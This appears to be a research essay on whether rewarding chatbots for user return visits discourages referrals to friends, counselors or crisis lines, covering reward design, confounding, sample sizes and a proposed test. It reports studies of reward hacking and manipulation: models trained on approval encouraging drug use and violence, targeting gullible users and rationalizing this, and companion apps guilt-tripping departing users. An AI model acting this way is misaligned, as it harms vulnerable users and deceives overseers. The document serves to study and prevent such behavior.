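| Wang and colleagues | No, it uses behavior within a session | Only through that behavior |
| Yan and colleagues | Yes, through answer accuracy | No, the transcripts are fixed |
| *Learning to Remember* | Yes, through average answer quality | Not merely because there are fewer sessions |
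| Ke and colleagues | Yes, through later use of a memory | In principle, but the trained agents don't write replies |
| Mehri and colleagues | No | No |
| Kang and colleagues | No | No |
| Jin and colleagues | No, only the user's history does | No |
| Wan and colleagues | No | No |

The techniques for rewarding a chatbot across sessions therefore exist, but in separate systems. Of these systems, only the recommender learns from return visits, and unlike the chatbots, it can't make referrals.

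Consumer products have meanwhile made long relationships with an assistant ordinary. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. The Japanese announcement, *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), says they run on the GPT-6 Astra model, can work around the clock on their own cloud computers, and keep learning from feedback and from working with the user. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as rivals to Meta's agent, Muse. An agent can learn a person's preferences by keeping notes, so this learning doesn't imply that the company rewards return visits or even changes the model's weights for each user.

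Agents like these also make sessions a worse measure of use. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says that Dots take on ongoing responsibilities and find ways to help before the user asks. An agent that can start a conversation could check in with someone who has stopped writing. A referral could also give it more tasks, such as finding a counselor with open appointments, booking one and sending a reminder. A reward for completed tasks might then favor a referral that a reward for hours of conversation would penalize.

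### Rewarding well-being instead

A reward that spans sessions can measure users' well-being instead of counting sessions. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being and ask users follow-up questions days or weeks later. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate the model, then to train it if the answers proved valid. The questions could cover regret, progress toward a goal, or general satisfaction with life, which psychologists already measure with established questionnaires.

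Suppose a survey one month after the breakup scores users' well-being from 0 to 1, and averages 0.80 after the referral and 0.60 after the question. If the survey score is the whole reward, the referral earns 0.20 more than the question, however often users visit. If the developer instead adds the score to the plain sum over sessions, its weight must exceed 12.75 to overcome the question's 2.55 lead in that sum.

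Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to build such a signal. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a user consider another person's perspective. The next is to train a network to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, which would play the same role as Kuaishou's critic but with a different target. The one that takes the most resources is to compare whole series of conversations and prefer those that end with less regret or more clarity. Their example is a user who keeps asking about a love interest's mixed signals. Telling the user that the other person is probably just busy may be a fine reply once, but weeks of that reassurance can delay an honest look at the situation.

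Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with a recommender system in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*. They surveyed users about items they had consumed, trained a network to predict everyone else's answers, and used the predictions as part of the reward. They report promising results from live tests on a large platform. However, they asked about particular items, and satisfaction with a recommendation is much easier to attribute to the system than satisfaction with life.

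Surveys can also bring retention back into the reward, because people who have left an app are less likely to answer its surveys. Suppose 90% of users answer the survey after the question but only 50% after the referral. If the developer counts each missing answer as zero, the question scores 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 and the referral 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. The reward favors the question even though people who received the referral are better off. Leaving out the missing answers fixes this example, but only if the people who answer resemble those who don't.

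Referrals may also have only a small effect on well-being. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people readily took personal advice from AI without becoming better off. If referrals do little to change well-being on average, their survey scores will be about the same as those of other replies, and subtracting the baseline will leave almost nothing. Any retention term in the same reward would then determine whether training favors referrals. A good measure of well-being should also give a referral a lower score when it leads to a poor counselor or an unsympathetic friend.

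Anderson and colleagues answer the worry that follow-ups would be noisy and intrusive by saying that companies should collect little data, and only with permission, and that engagement measures already shape people's lives without such scrutiny. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users should choose the mode and be able to overrule the assistant. They also reject the idea that product design alone would be enough, because training a model for immediate approval would continue to undermine it. The commercial obstacle is harder to answer, because a company would have to accept losing some sessions to offer such a mode.

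Developers can also encourage referrals without waiting for outcomes. In *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts to make ChatGPT better at recognizing distress and guiding people toward real-world support. The update reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65 to 80%. Judging the reply directly avoids both the missing surveys and the month-long delay. It is a good defense as long as the training update depends on the reply's score rather than a sum over sessions.

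## Whether the effect of one referral on later use can be measured

Retention labels, version selection and rewards that span sessions can penalize a referral for lost sessions only if it leads to less later use than the reply the chatbot would otherwise have written. Nobody can observe that difference for a single user. In the running example, the user got the referral and came back six times in a month. The ten sessions that would have followed the question never happened, so there is no record of them.

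Group-relative training methods such as GRPO compare several replies to the same prompt, but a real user reads only one of them. If the model drafts four replies, the company can record later behavior only for the one the user saw. For the other three, it has to estimate that behavior using a reward model that predicts whether the user will return, a simulated user, or logs of what other people did after similar conversations.

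*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) simulates the user for agents that use software tools during a conversation. The agent makes several complete attempts at each task with a user model whose weights stay fixed, and each attempt earns 1 or 0 depending on the final state of a database. The attempts can be compared fairly because the simulated user is the same in each. A simulated user who could also choose not to return would have to be fitted to data about real people, and any error in those data would carry over into the simulator.

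*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes two valid ways to compare the effects of two replies. One is to restore the exact situation before the reply, try each reply, and let everything afterward follow the same rules, which is impossible with real users. The other is to compare logged cases that share the same situation. Among those cases, the choice of reply must be unrelated to how each user would have reacted to either one, and both replies must have some chance of occurring. An experiment that assigns replies at random meets both conditions.

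### How many users an experiment needs

Suppose a company flips a coin whenever someone writes about a breakup, sends either the referral or the question, and checks a week later who has returned. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a rule of thumb for the size of such tests:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of users in each arm, σ² is the variance of the outcome, and δ is the effect to detect. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ and, if there is no effect, a 5% chance of a false positive.

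If the referral lowers the chance of return from 0.70 to 0.55, δ is 0.15. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.234 at the midpoint of 0.625. The rule then gives 16 × 0.234 / 0.0225, or about 170 conversations per arm, which a large chatbot company could collect in an afternoon.

A live test of two whole versions is much less sensitive. Suppose 1% of users have such a conversation during the test, and the new version replaces the question with a referral in half of them. The overall return rate then falls by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.00075. This is 200 times smaller than 0.15, so the test needs 40,000 times as many users to detect it.

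| Comparison | Effect on return rate | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Random replies within breakup conversations | 0.15 | 170 |
| Two versions, counting only users who wrote about a breakup | 0.075 | 670, from about 67,000 in the test |
| Two versions, counting everyone | 0.00075 | 6.7 million |

The middle row shows how much a company gains by knowing which users are relevant. It has to identify them by what they wrote before the two versions' replies could differ. Otherwise, the version a user got might affect whether that user is counted.

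Han and colleagues' live test of heart reactions had at least a million prompts per version. Even if every prompt had come from a different user, a test with a million users per version could reliably detect only changes of about 0.19 percentage points or more in a return rate like this one. The referral effect in the example is smaller, at 0.075 points.

These figures suggest that lost sessions are more likely to affect the model's weights through return labels than through version selection. A return label applies to a single conversation, so a reward model can learn from the few conversations where a referral was an option. Version selection uses an overall return rate, which mixes those few with conversations about recipes, homework and everything else.

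However, a company can act on a difference too small to establish statistically. If two versions of a chatbot differed only in their referrals and each had 100,000 users, the one that referred less would show the higher return rate about 64% of the time. With a million users each, it would do so 86% of the time. Real versions also differ in tone, speed and accuracy. If those differences shift each version's return rate independently, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the version that refers less will show the higher rate only about 52% of the time, no matter how large the test is.

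The figure of 170 also covers only the average effect. A company might want to know whether referrals reduce later sessions more among people with close friends than among people without them. It would need about 750 conversations for each combination of group and reply, or 3,000 in all, to distinguish a drop of 0.20 in one group from a drop of 0.10 in the other. That is still few for a popular chatbot, but the number grows quickly as the company divides users more finely. A company also can't responsibly randomize some referrals, such as by withholding a crisis line from half of its suicidal users to learn how many come back.

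### When the logs give the wrong sign

Most companies have far more data from ordinary logs than from experiments. In those logs, whatever led the chatbot to give a particular reply may also affect whether the user returns.

Suppose half of the users are distressed. Without a referral, distressed users return with probability 0.80 and the others with probability 0.50. A referral lowers either figure by 0.15. The chatbot refers 80% of distressed users and 5% of the others. For 4,000 users, the logs would look like this:

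| | Referred | Returned | Not referred | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 1,600 | 1,040 (65%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Others | 100 | 35 (35%) | 1,900 | 950 (50%) |
| All | 1,700 | 1,075 (63%) | 2,300 | 1,270 (55%) |

Referrals lower the return rate by 15 points in each group, but in the combined data users return more often after a referral (63% versus 55%) because nearly all referrals go to distressed users, who come back often anyway. If the company used the combined rates as its retention term, the referral would score 0.70 + 0.63w and the question 0.65 + 0.55w. Any positive weight w on retention would then encourage referrals, even though they reduce return visits.

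Confounding can also exaggerate how much referrals reduce later use. If distressed users returned less often, at 0.50 against 0.80 for the others, the same chatbot would have return rates of 37% after referrals and 75% otherwise. The apparent drop would be 38 points instead of 15, and the question would score higher than the referral once the weight passed about 0.13 instead of one third. Training on a retention label built from logs can therefore make referrals more or less frequent for reasons unrelated to their effect.

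### When reading the conversation corrects the error

A reward model that takes the conversation as input can in principle learn the rows of the table separately. For a distressed user, it would predict 65% after a referral and 80% after a question. For anyone else, it would predict 35% and 50%. The 15-point loss would then appear in every comparison between replies to the same prompt.

The effect of a referral is easier to measure for chatbots than for doctors or salespeople, whose reasons for a choice often go unrecorded. A chatbot usually picks its words at random, with probabilities that depend on the text it is given. If the reward model is given all of that text too, then among conversations with identical text, chance alone decides who gets a referral, and the logs contain many small experiments. The company can also estimate the probability of a referral by having the chatbot write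 many replies to the same message. In the example, weighting each logged return by one over the probability of the kind of reply the user got recovers the correct averages, 50% with referrals and 65% without.

The correction fails if the chatbot used information that the reward model doesn't receive. For example, a user might describe a panic attack at the start of a thirty-turn conversation, and the chatbot could respond to it after the description had dropped out of the ten-turn window that Meta's heart predictor used. The chatbot might also use notes from earlier sessions that aren't in the training data. Pooling logs from several chatbot versions creates a similar problem, because a version that makes more referrals may also be friendlier, which could itself affect later use.

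A rough indication of distress may not be enough to correct the estimate. Suppose the reward model can identify distress only from wording that is right 80% of the time for both distressed and other users, while the chatbot has notes that show who is distressed. Among users who sound distressed, return rates are then 64.5% after a referral and 63.7% without one. Among those who don't, they are 59% and 51.5%. Referrals still appear to raise return rates in both groups, although they actually lower them. If the wording is right 95% of the time, the estimates correctly show losses in both groups, but of only 9 and 2 points.

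Zhang gives a short proof that even the sign of a referral's effect can be impossible to recover. In the breakup example, suppose every user writes the same message, half have a close friend, and the chatbot has notes showing which ones do. It refers only those users, and everyone comes back. Perhaps the users with friends would have left without the referral, and the others would have returned either way. Then referrals raise the average return rate by 50 percentage points. Or perhaps the users with friends would have returned either way, and a referral would have driven away the users without friends. Then referrals lower the rate by 50 points. Both cases produce identical logs, so no amount of data without the notes is enough to distinguish them.

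The logs must also contain replies both with and without a referral. If a chatbot always refers distressed users, its logs provide no evidence of what they would do without a referral, and a reward model would have to extrapolate from other users. Having few replies of one kind is less of a problem for a large company. If the chatbot refers 5% of users with a given kind of message, detecting the 15-point drop takes about 1,750 conversations in total, compared with 330 under an even split. If it refers one in a thousand, detecting the drop takes about 83,000.

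### How little one reply tells about a return

Even with complete text, learning the effect of a referral would barely improve a network's predictions of who returns. Suppose half of breakup conversations contain a referral. The difference between return probabilities of 0.70 and 0.55 accounts for only 2.4% of the variance in who returns after those conversations. If breakup conversations make up 1% of the training data, it accounts for about 0.02% of the variance across all the data. A company that wanted the network to learn the effect would have to train on relevant conversations separately or give them extra weight.

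Han and colleagues could predict live changes in several user signals besides hearts, but they caution that signals unrelated to particular replies, or very long-term ones such as retention, can be much harder to model. Whether a user returns a week later may depend on their job, a rival product or a call from a friend.

In *Retentive Relevance*, a study of video recommendations at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tried to link a single video to later use by asking users, right after they watched it, how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. A model that used each user's habits over 28 days and that day's activity predicted next-day return with 78% accuracy. Adding the user's answer raised accuracy to 83%. Asking whether the video had been worth the user's time did not improve the prediction.

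The choice between those two questions could matter a great deal for a referral. Someone who has just decided to call a friend may find the chatbot's advice well worth the time but have no plan to come back. A label based on whether people plan to return might penalize the referral, while one based on whether the advice was worth their time would probably reward it. Neither label measures what the reply caused, because people who say they will return may have already intended to.

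Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict the answers and used it to adjust the ranking of videos. In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. The margin is nearly as large as the gain, even though the change affected video rankings in general. An effect confined to a few conversations about breakups would be much harder to detect in sessions per user.

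### How recommender teams handle noisy attribution

Recommender teams have worked on this problem longer than chatbot developers. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes the connection between a single recommendation and a later visit as weak and uses other signals as stand-ins for the visit, as Pinterest does. Pinterest also requires each stand-in to keep predicting visits after accounting for related signals. The screening model that Wang and colleagues built for this purpose ranks a user who will become more active above one who won't about 65 to 70% of the time. This accuracy is enough for choosing which signals to try in live tests but far from enough for assigning credit for one visit.

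In a talk at the software conference QCon (2024), Saurabh Gupta and Gaurav Chakravorty recommended trying windows of several lengths, because a longer window matches the company's long-term goal more closely but makes it harder to establish what caused the later use. In the breakup example, a return the next morning is probably related to the previous night's reply, while a return on day 29 could have many causes. But only a long window would show that someone stayed away for a month.

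Spotify extended the window to 60 days. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) compares the difficulty of measuring one recommendation's effect on months of listening to that of measuring a single unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. Spotify's system avoids this difficulty by predicting listening to the recommended podcast instead of total use of the app. It estimates whether the user will try the podcast, how that would change the user's history with it, and how much more of it the user would then play over the following weeks. In offline experiments, this method needed up to 120,000 times less data than a generic approach. In one live test, it raised listening time from recommendations by 81% among affected users over 60 days.

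A chatbot company could use the same method by counting only later sessions about the breakup. Suppose a referral reduces these by two a month. If the monthly total of sessions has a standard deviation of 10, detecting that drop takes 400 users per arm. If breakup sessions alone have a standard deviation of 2, it takes 16. But the narrower count includes the sessions lost to a referral and leaves out those gained when a user trusts the chatbot more after good advice and returns to plan a holiday or write a job application. Training on it could therefore discourage referrals that raise total use. Spotify's measure has a similar limitation, but a podcast recommendation is meant to increase listening to the podcast, whereas a good referral may be meant to end the conversations about the breakup.

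### Credit across days

Researchers who train agents on long tasks also try to work out which step caused a late result. Zhang's survey of 69 papers through July 2026 covers tasks that typically run from ten to more than a hundred turns. Standard GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit. Zhang estimates that in a hundred-turn task with a yes-or-no result, the signal for each action is roughly a hundred times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. There would be much the same difficulty if a chatbot's forty replies to a user over three weeks all shared the credit for one return.

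Emotional support is the closest setting to the breakup example. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that each reply changes the user's state, so two attempts at the same conversation diverge from the first turn and their later replies can't be directly compared. In their training, a language model judges after each reply how far a simulated user remains from having their emotional needs met. The reward for the reply is the reduction in that distance, plus credit for later reductions. On a benchmark of long support conversations, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.2 after this training, compared with 73.6 after GRPO and 68.9 without either.

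A company could replace the emotional distance with a predicted chance of return. If the prediction fell from 0.72 to 0.60 after the referral and the user's thank-you, the referral would be penalized by 0.12 immediately rather than a week later. This would remove the delay but not the confounding, because the predictions would come from the same logs. The method also compares attempts at the same turn number, which is reasonable within one conversation, but one user's fourth session may come two days after the first and another's after two months.

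*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) instead has the model score a past action twice, first with only the information it had at the time and then with the final outcome added. If the outcome makes the action look more likely, the action gets more weight. In the breakup case, a model told that the user stayed away for a month might score the referral as more likely and give it a larger share of the responsibility. But the scores depend on what the model has learned about why people leave, which could be wrong. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe the weights as measuring relevance, not causal contribution.

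The scoring rule creates a further problem for lost sessions. Each weight multiplies the final reward, so if a return counts as 1 and an absence as 0, every reply before an absence gets a target of 0, whatever its weight. The weights could single out the referral only if the developer scored absences as negative. The experiments also use household tasks and online shopping with at most 50 steps, which a program can run again.

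Yan and colleagues train a memory system across sessions, and they know which session contains the evidence for each test question. They can therefore credit a correct answer to the way the system stored that session. Training on return visits lacks this information, because a missed visit doesn't show which earlier conversation caused it.

None of these methods replaces random assignment, but a company could use one to score every reply and then check the scores with a small experiment. Zhang recommends such a check for any credit estimate that rests on prediction. In the confounding example, referrals appeared to raise returns by 8 points in the uncorrected logs. An experiment with 170 breakup conversations per arm would very probably show that this estimate was wrong. After correcting the error, the company would have a retention label that penalizes referrals more accurately.

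## Other reasons a chatbot may refer less, and how to tell them apart

Suppose one version of a chatbot suggests a friend or a counselor in 60% of conversations about breakups, and the next version does so in 40%. A reward for return visits could cause that drop. So could thumbs-down ratings on the old version's referrals, engineers' efforts to make replies less preachy, or training on unrelated conversations that taught the model to ask more questions. In every case, the company loses fewer sessions to referrals, even if the training didn't measure sessions. A low or falling referral rate is therefore weak evidence of a retention incentive.

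### Users who dislike being sent away

Someone who writes to a chatbot at midnight presumably wants to talk to it, and a suggestion to talk to someone else can feel like a dismissal. If users show their annoyance immediately, the referral gets a lower rating within the conversation. Training on single conversations then makes referrals rarer, even if every user comes back the next day.

Training on immediate approval can change a model's behavior a great deal, even when retention can't affect the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama 3 model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In their therapy setting, a user described a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and the model wrote one reply. A second language model, playing the user, rated the reply, and the conversation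 ended, so nothing the user did later could affect the reward. Within a few rounds of training, the model went from giving sensible advice to encouraging users to do what they already wanted, including drug use and violence.

In another version of the experiment, only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The prompts described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage the 2% while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

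These experiments measured encouragement of harm, not referrals. Williams and colleagues also decided how the simulated users would rate replies, so the results show how such ratings affect a model during training, but not how many real users give them. Still, the results show that a model can learn to indulge particular users even when its training contains no later sessions.

A loss of referrals could be just as hard to see in an average. Suppose 80% of users rate a referral 0.80, 20% rate it 0.30, and everyone rates the open-ended question 0.65. The referral's average rating is 0.70, as in the running example. With the usual even starting odds and drift penalty (β = 0.05), a model that can't distinguish the two groups refers 73% of all users after training. A model that can distinguish them refers 95% of the first group and about 0.1% of the second. The overall rate is then slightly higher,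 at 76%, even though the second group almost never gets a referral.

Evidence from real products is less direct. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes in its April 2025 update, including the reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. When a user doesn't want to see a counselor, the agreeable reply is to drop the subject. OpenAI did not report whether the update changed how often ChatGPT referred people.

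Han and colleagues at Meta noticed that their predictor of heart reactions sometimes penalized valid refusals, because people rarely react warmly when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so they used a separate safety reward to counteract the problem. A referral that comes with a refusal, such as telling the user to ask a doctor about a dose instead of answering, would probably be penalized too. This might not happen when the referral comes with sympathy, since the reply described earlier that ended with a list of support resources had the higher predicted chance of a heart.

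Meta's AI characters also became less preachy over 15 versions. Nie and colleagues report that the share of replies a language model judged preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. On user traffic, unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. Advice to get therapy can sound preachy, so some referrals may have been dropped too. But the preachiness measure also improves when a character stops moralizing about a user's jokes, so it is a poor substitute for counting referrals.

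### Habits from prolonging one conversation

Training can also teach a model to prolong a conversation even when the reward doesn't count later sessions. This can happen when the reward is for getting another message or for the sum of reply scores, or when the reward model is flawed, as in the counseling experiments at Sword Health. The habit might spread from ordinary turns to every turn where the user seems about to leave. The model would then respond to "I think I'll call my sister" with another question, and would seldom suggest such a call itself.

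Some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, discourage people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o exchange four pairs of messages with a companion chatbot and then sent a scripted goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. On five apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something left unsaid. Rates ranged from 59% on PolyBuzz to 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none.

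The audit doesn't show what caused the clingy goodbyes, which could come from training or from instructions to play a possessive character. Two years earlier, Chai had described choosing replies that kept users writing, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps. Disclosed training methods therefore don't reliably predict the results of this audit.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. After a 15-minute chat, participants said goodbye and got one of six replies. Other participants read an exchange with the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

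| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 70 |

Grabbing and begging prolonged the conversation but made people more inclined to quit the app. A model trained on return visits should learn to avoid these replies, while one trained on conversation length might learn to use them, so clingy goodbyes are better evidence of a short training horizon than of a retention incentive. The hint prolonged the conversation most and did not significantly change the intention to quit, so either kind of training could favor it. However, people stated these intentions about an imaginary app and may not act on them.

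A habit learned in one kind of conversation can appear in others. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned on one topic consistently carried over to related topics, and often to quite different settings. They did not test whether a model trained on single conversations would act to secure later ones.

One way to test this would be to train the model on single conversations, then let it choose between prolonging the present conversation and arranging another. For example, it could ask one more question tonight or tell the user to get some sleep and report back tomorrow. A model that had only learned to prolong conversations would ask the question, while one that pursued later sessions would more often suggest reporting back tomorrow, if the simulated users made clear which reply would bring them back.

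### Training that favors referrals

Developers also train models to refer people, as OpenAI did with help from mental health experts. Rewards for safety or for following written rules can make referrals more likely too. Since January 2026, California law has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

This pressure can hide a retention incentive. As in the earlier crisis example, a modest reward for return visits mostly affects referrals that raters consider optional. A chatbot could therefore pass a test of crisis referrals even if it had a strong incentive not to make ordinary ones.

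Safety training doesn't always outweigh user approval, though. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety data into their training, up to 75% of the total, and it did little to reduce the harmful behavior. It did improve the models' scores on safety tests, which could make a developer think it had worked. Rewarding the specific referral is likely to protect it better than adding general safety examples, because training can then include a direct comparison between that referral and the reply that would replace it.

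### Crisis referrals

When a user first mentions suicide, current chatbots nearly always refer them to outside help. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a statement of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. In 99.7% of the conversations, the first reply recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person.

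The simulated user then declined up to ten times, stopping once a reply no longer contained a referral. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Nepal and colleagues also compared two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every case. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half.

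Chatbots that stopped referring sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 between persistence in referring and such statements). A retention incentive might produce this pattern. A model trained to please users or to respect a clear refusal would behave the same way, because one of the scripted refusals was "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and going along with it also keeps the user in the conversation. Nepal and colleagues say their data can't show why newer versions persist less.

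More persistence isn't always better, either. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. The tests used the models without the instructions and safeguards that a consumer app may add, so rates in the apps could differ.

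*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, a TIME article from October 2026 (Nix, 2026), reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The research behind the article appears to be a benchmark from the company Scale AI, which *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations. For each one, they revised and expanded a model-drafted list of what a good reply should do. Three language models then checked the final replies of 25 chatbots against these lists.

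In 35.3% of the conversations where a chatbot met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources. The figure was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest. However, the chatbot often missed a criterion because its guidance was incomplete or generic. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed resource criterion and found that the chatbot offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them. If the sample is representative, only about 2% of all recognized crises (5.5% of 35.3%) ended without one. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had offered a route earlier but left it out of the final reply, the only one scored.

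Rein and colleagues also showed models a reply that had missed a criterion next to one that met it. Usually, when told the criterion, the models could pick out the reply that met it but didn't consider that reply better. When the criterion concerned resources, the models argued in 39.4% of their explanations that leaving them out was right. So the omissions often match the models' preferences between replies, although that doesn't show how the preferences arose.

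A model's explanation for referring less would not establish the cause either. Williams and colleagues trained models on user approval, and the models produced written reasoning that justified the rewarded behavior, usually by appealing to the user's well-being. A model that had learned to avoid referrals because they led to fewer sessions might likewise write that the user needed to feel heard.

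Chatbots can improve on other safety measures while they repeat referrals less often. Axios' *Study* (2026) covers more than 50,000 conversations simulated by the nonprofit Transluce, in which leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. Encouraging suicide and declining to repeat a referral are different failures, so a trend in one is little evidence of a trend in the other.

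### Ordinary referrals

Suggestions to call a friend or see a counselor after a breakup are more relevant to the retention question than crisis referrals are. But they are harder to measure, because it is often unclear whether a reply should have included such a suggestion.

The best figures from real use are for referrals to professionals. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, analyzed conversations that 766 people donated along with their answers to a depression questionnaire. In conversations about physical or mental health, ChatGPT directed people with lower depression scores to a professional 16.0% of the time, and people with higher scores 16.9% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, even though people with higher scores sought support about twice as often.

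These rates are much lower than those in the suicide tests, but they come from very different conversations. About 71% of the health conversations were about physical health, and many probably needed no referral. A language model assigned the labels, and Sehgal and colleagues did not validate them against human judgments. The labels also leave out suggestions to talk to a friend or relative.

Two benchmarks come closer to measuring ordinary referrals. *INTIMA* (2025) has one category for replies that suggest talking to a human and another for replies that present the chatbot as better than human company. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests whether assistants fail to encourage human connection when a user is lonely, dependent on the assistant or in conflict with someone. In practice, its grading instructions fail a reply if it does something like offering the assistant as a replacement for people or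 endorsing the user's withdrawal from them. The open-ended question in the breakup example does neither, so it would pass. Detecting a decline in ordinary referrals requires counting them in conversations where a sensible friend might have made one.

### A test that separates the causes

Even a perfect count would not show the cause. An experiment could isolate it by varying how much a referral reduces later sessions while keeping users' immediate reactions the same. A researcher would train identical copies of a model on conversations with simulated users, who always rate the referral 0.70 and the question 0.65. A user returns for ten later sessions after the question. After the referral, the user returns for ten, eight, six or two, depending on the training run.

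The researcher would repeat these runs under four kinds of training:

- **Per-conversation ratings.** The reward is the immediate rating alone.
- **Retention labels.** The reward also includes a predicted chance that the user returns within a week.
- **Session-summed reward.** The reward adds up the ratings from all of a user's sessions.
- **Version selection.** Training uses only immediate ratings, but the researcher produces five candidates and keeps the one whose users return most.

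The table shows the predicted share of referrals after training, with the same drift penalty and even starting odds as before. The assumptions are that each lost session lowers the chance of a return within a week by 3.75 points, as in the earlier example, and that the retention label has a weight of 0.5. Each later session adds 0.65 to the summed reward. For version selection, the candidates' referral rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and their other differences make return rates vary by 1 point.

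| Sessions lost to a referral | Per-conversation ratings | Retention labels | Session-summed reward | Version selection, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 56% | Almost 0% | 66% |
| 4 | 73% | 38% | Almost 0% | 63% |
| 8 | 73% | 12% | Almost 0% | 62% |

If lost sessions cannot affect training, referrals should stay flat in the first column. If they fell there, the training procedure would be responding to later sessions in some unintended way, as Q-learning did with some of Krueger and colleagues' small agents. If a reward label can carry information about retention, referrals should decline steadily under retention labels. A flat result under those labels would suggest that the predictor had failed to learn the effect of a referral, which is a real possibility because one reply reveals little about whether a user will return.

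With the summed reward, referrals should collapse as soon as each one leads to even two fewer sessions. Version selection should produce a smaller drop that soon levels off, because the researcher can only choose among the existing candidates. Further rounds of selection could lower the referral rate again if new candidates inherit the winner's lower rate. The drop is much larger in this simulation than in a real release, because every simulated user has a problem for which a referral is an option.

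The other causes change how often the chatbot refers users, but they don't make that rate depend on the number of lost sessions. If users dislike referrals and rate them 0.60, per-conversation training leads to a referral rate of 27% however many sessions a referral loses. If earlier training to prolong conversations leaves the model making one referral for every four questions, the new training raises the rate to 40%, again regardless of the number of lost sessions. A safety reward for referrals would raise the rate for every number of lost sessions. A researcher with all the runs could tell which cause was responsible, but a chatbot company that saw only one of these rates could not.

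The comparison has to hold the group of users constant as well, because ratings can become less favorable to referrals when satisfied users leave. Drawing prompts and ratings from a fixed pool prevents this. The researcher could then add runs in which departures change the pool, to see how much those departures alone reduce referrals.

Another check would be to shuffle the return records among users. The retention labels would then contain the same values but no information about referrals, so the referral rate should go back to 73%. If it stayed low, something other than the link between referrals and returns would be causing the drop.

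*PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users flattered the model more than real users did and sought a closer relationship with it from the start, and that they kept doing so however the model responded. Such users might object to a referral more strongly than real people would. Using a fixed rule to set the ratings, instead of asking the simulated user, would keep this bias out of the immediate reward, but the users' messages could still affect how the model writes.

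None of the experiments described so far varies the number of sessions a language model loses by making a referral. Williams and colleagues come closest, because they trained models on simulated users' immediate approval and also tried horizons of up to ten steps. The longer horizons did not significantly increase harmful behavior compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable, and the researchers suspected that their method optimized poorly over several steps.

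The same weakness could make a real retention incentive look absent in the proposed test. To check for this, the researcher could include runs in which a referral brings the user back for two extra sessions. Under retention labels, the referral rate should then rise to about 85%. If it didn't, a flat result in the other runs would be little evidence that the incentive is absent. Williams and colleagues have published their code, and a basic version of the test would mainly require adding referrals and a rule for when users return.
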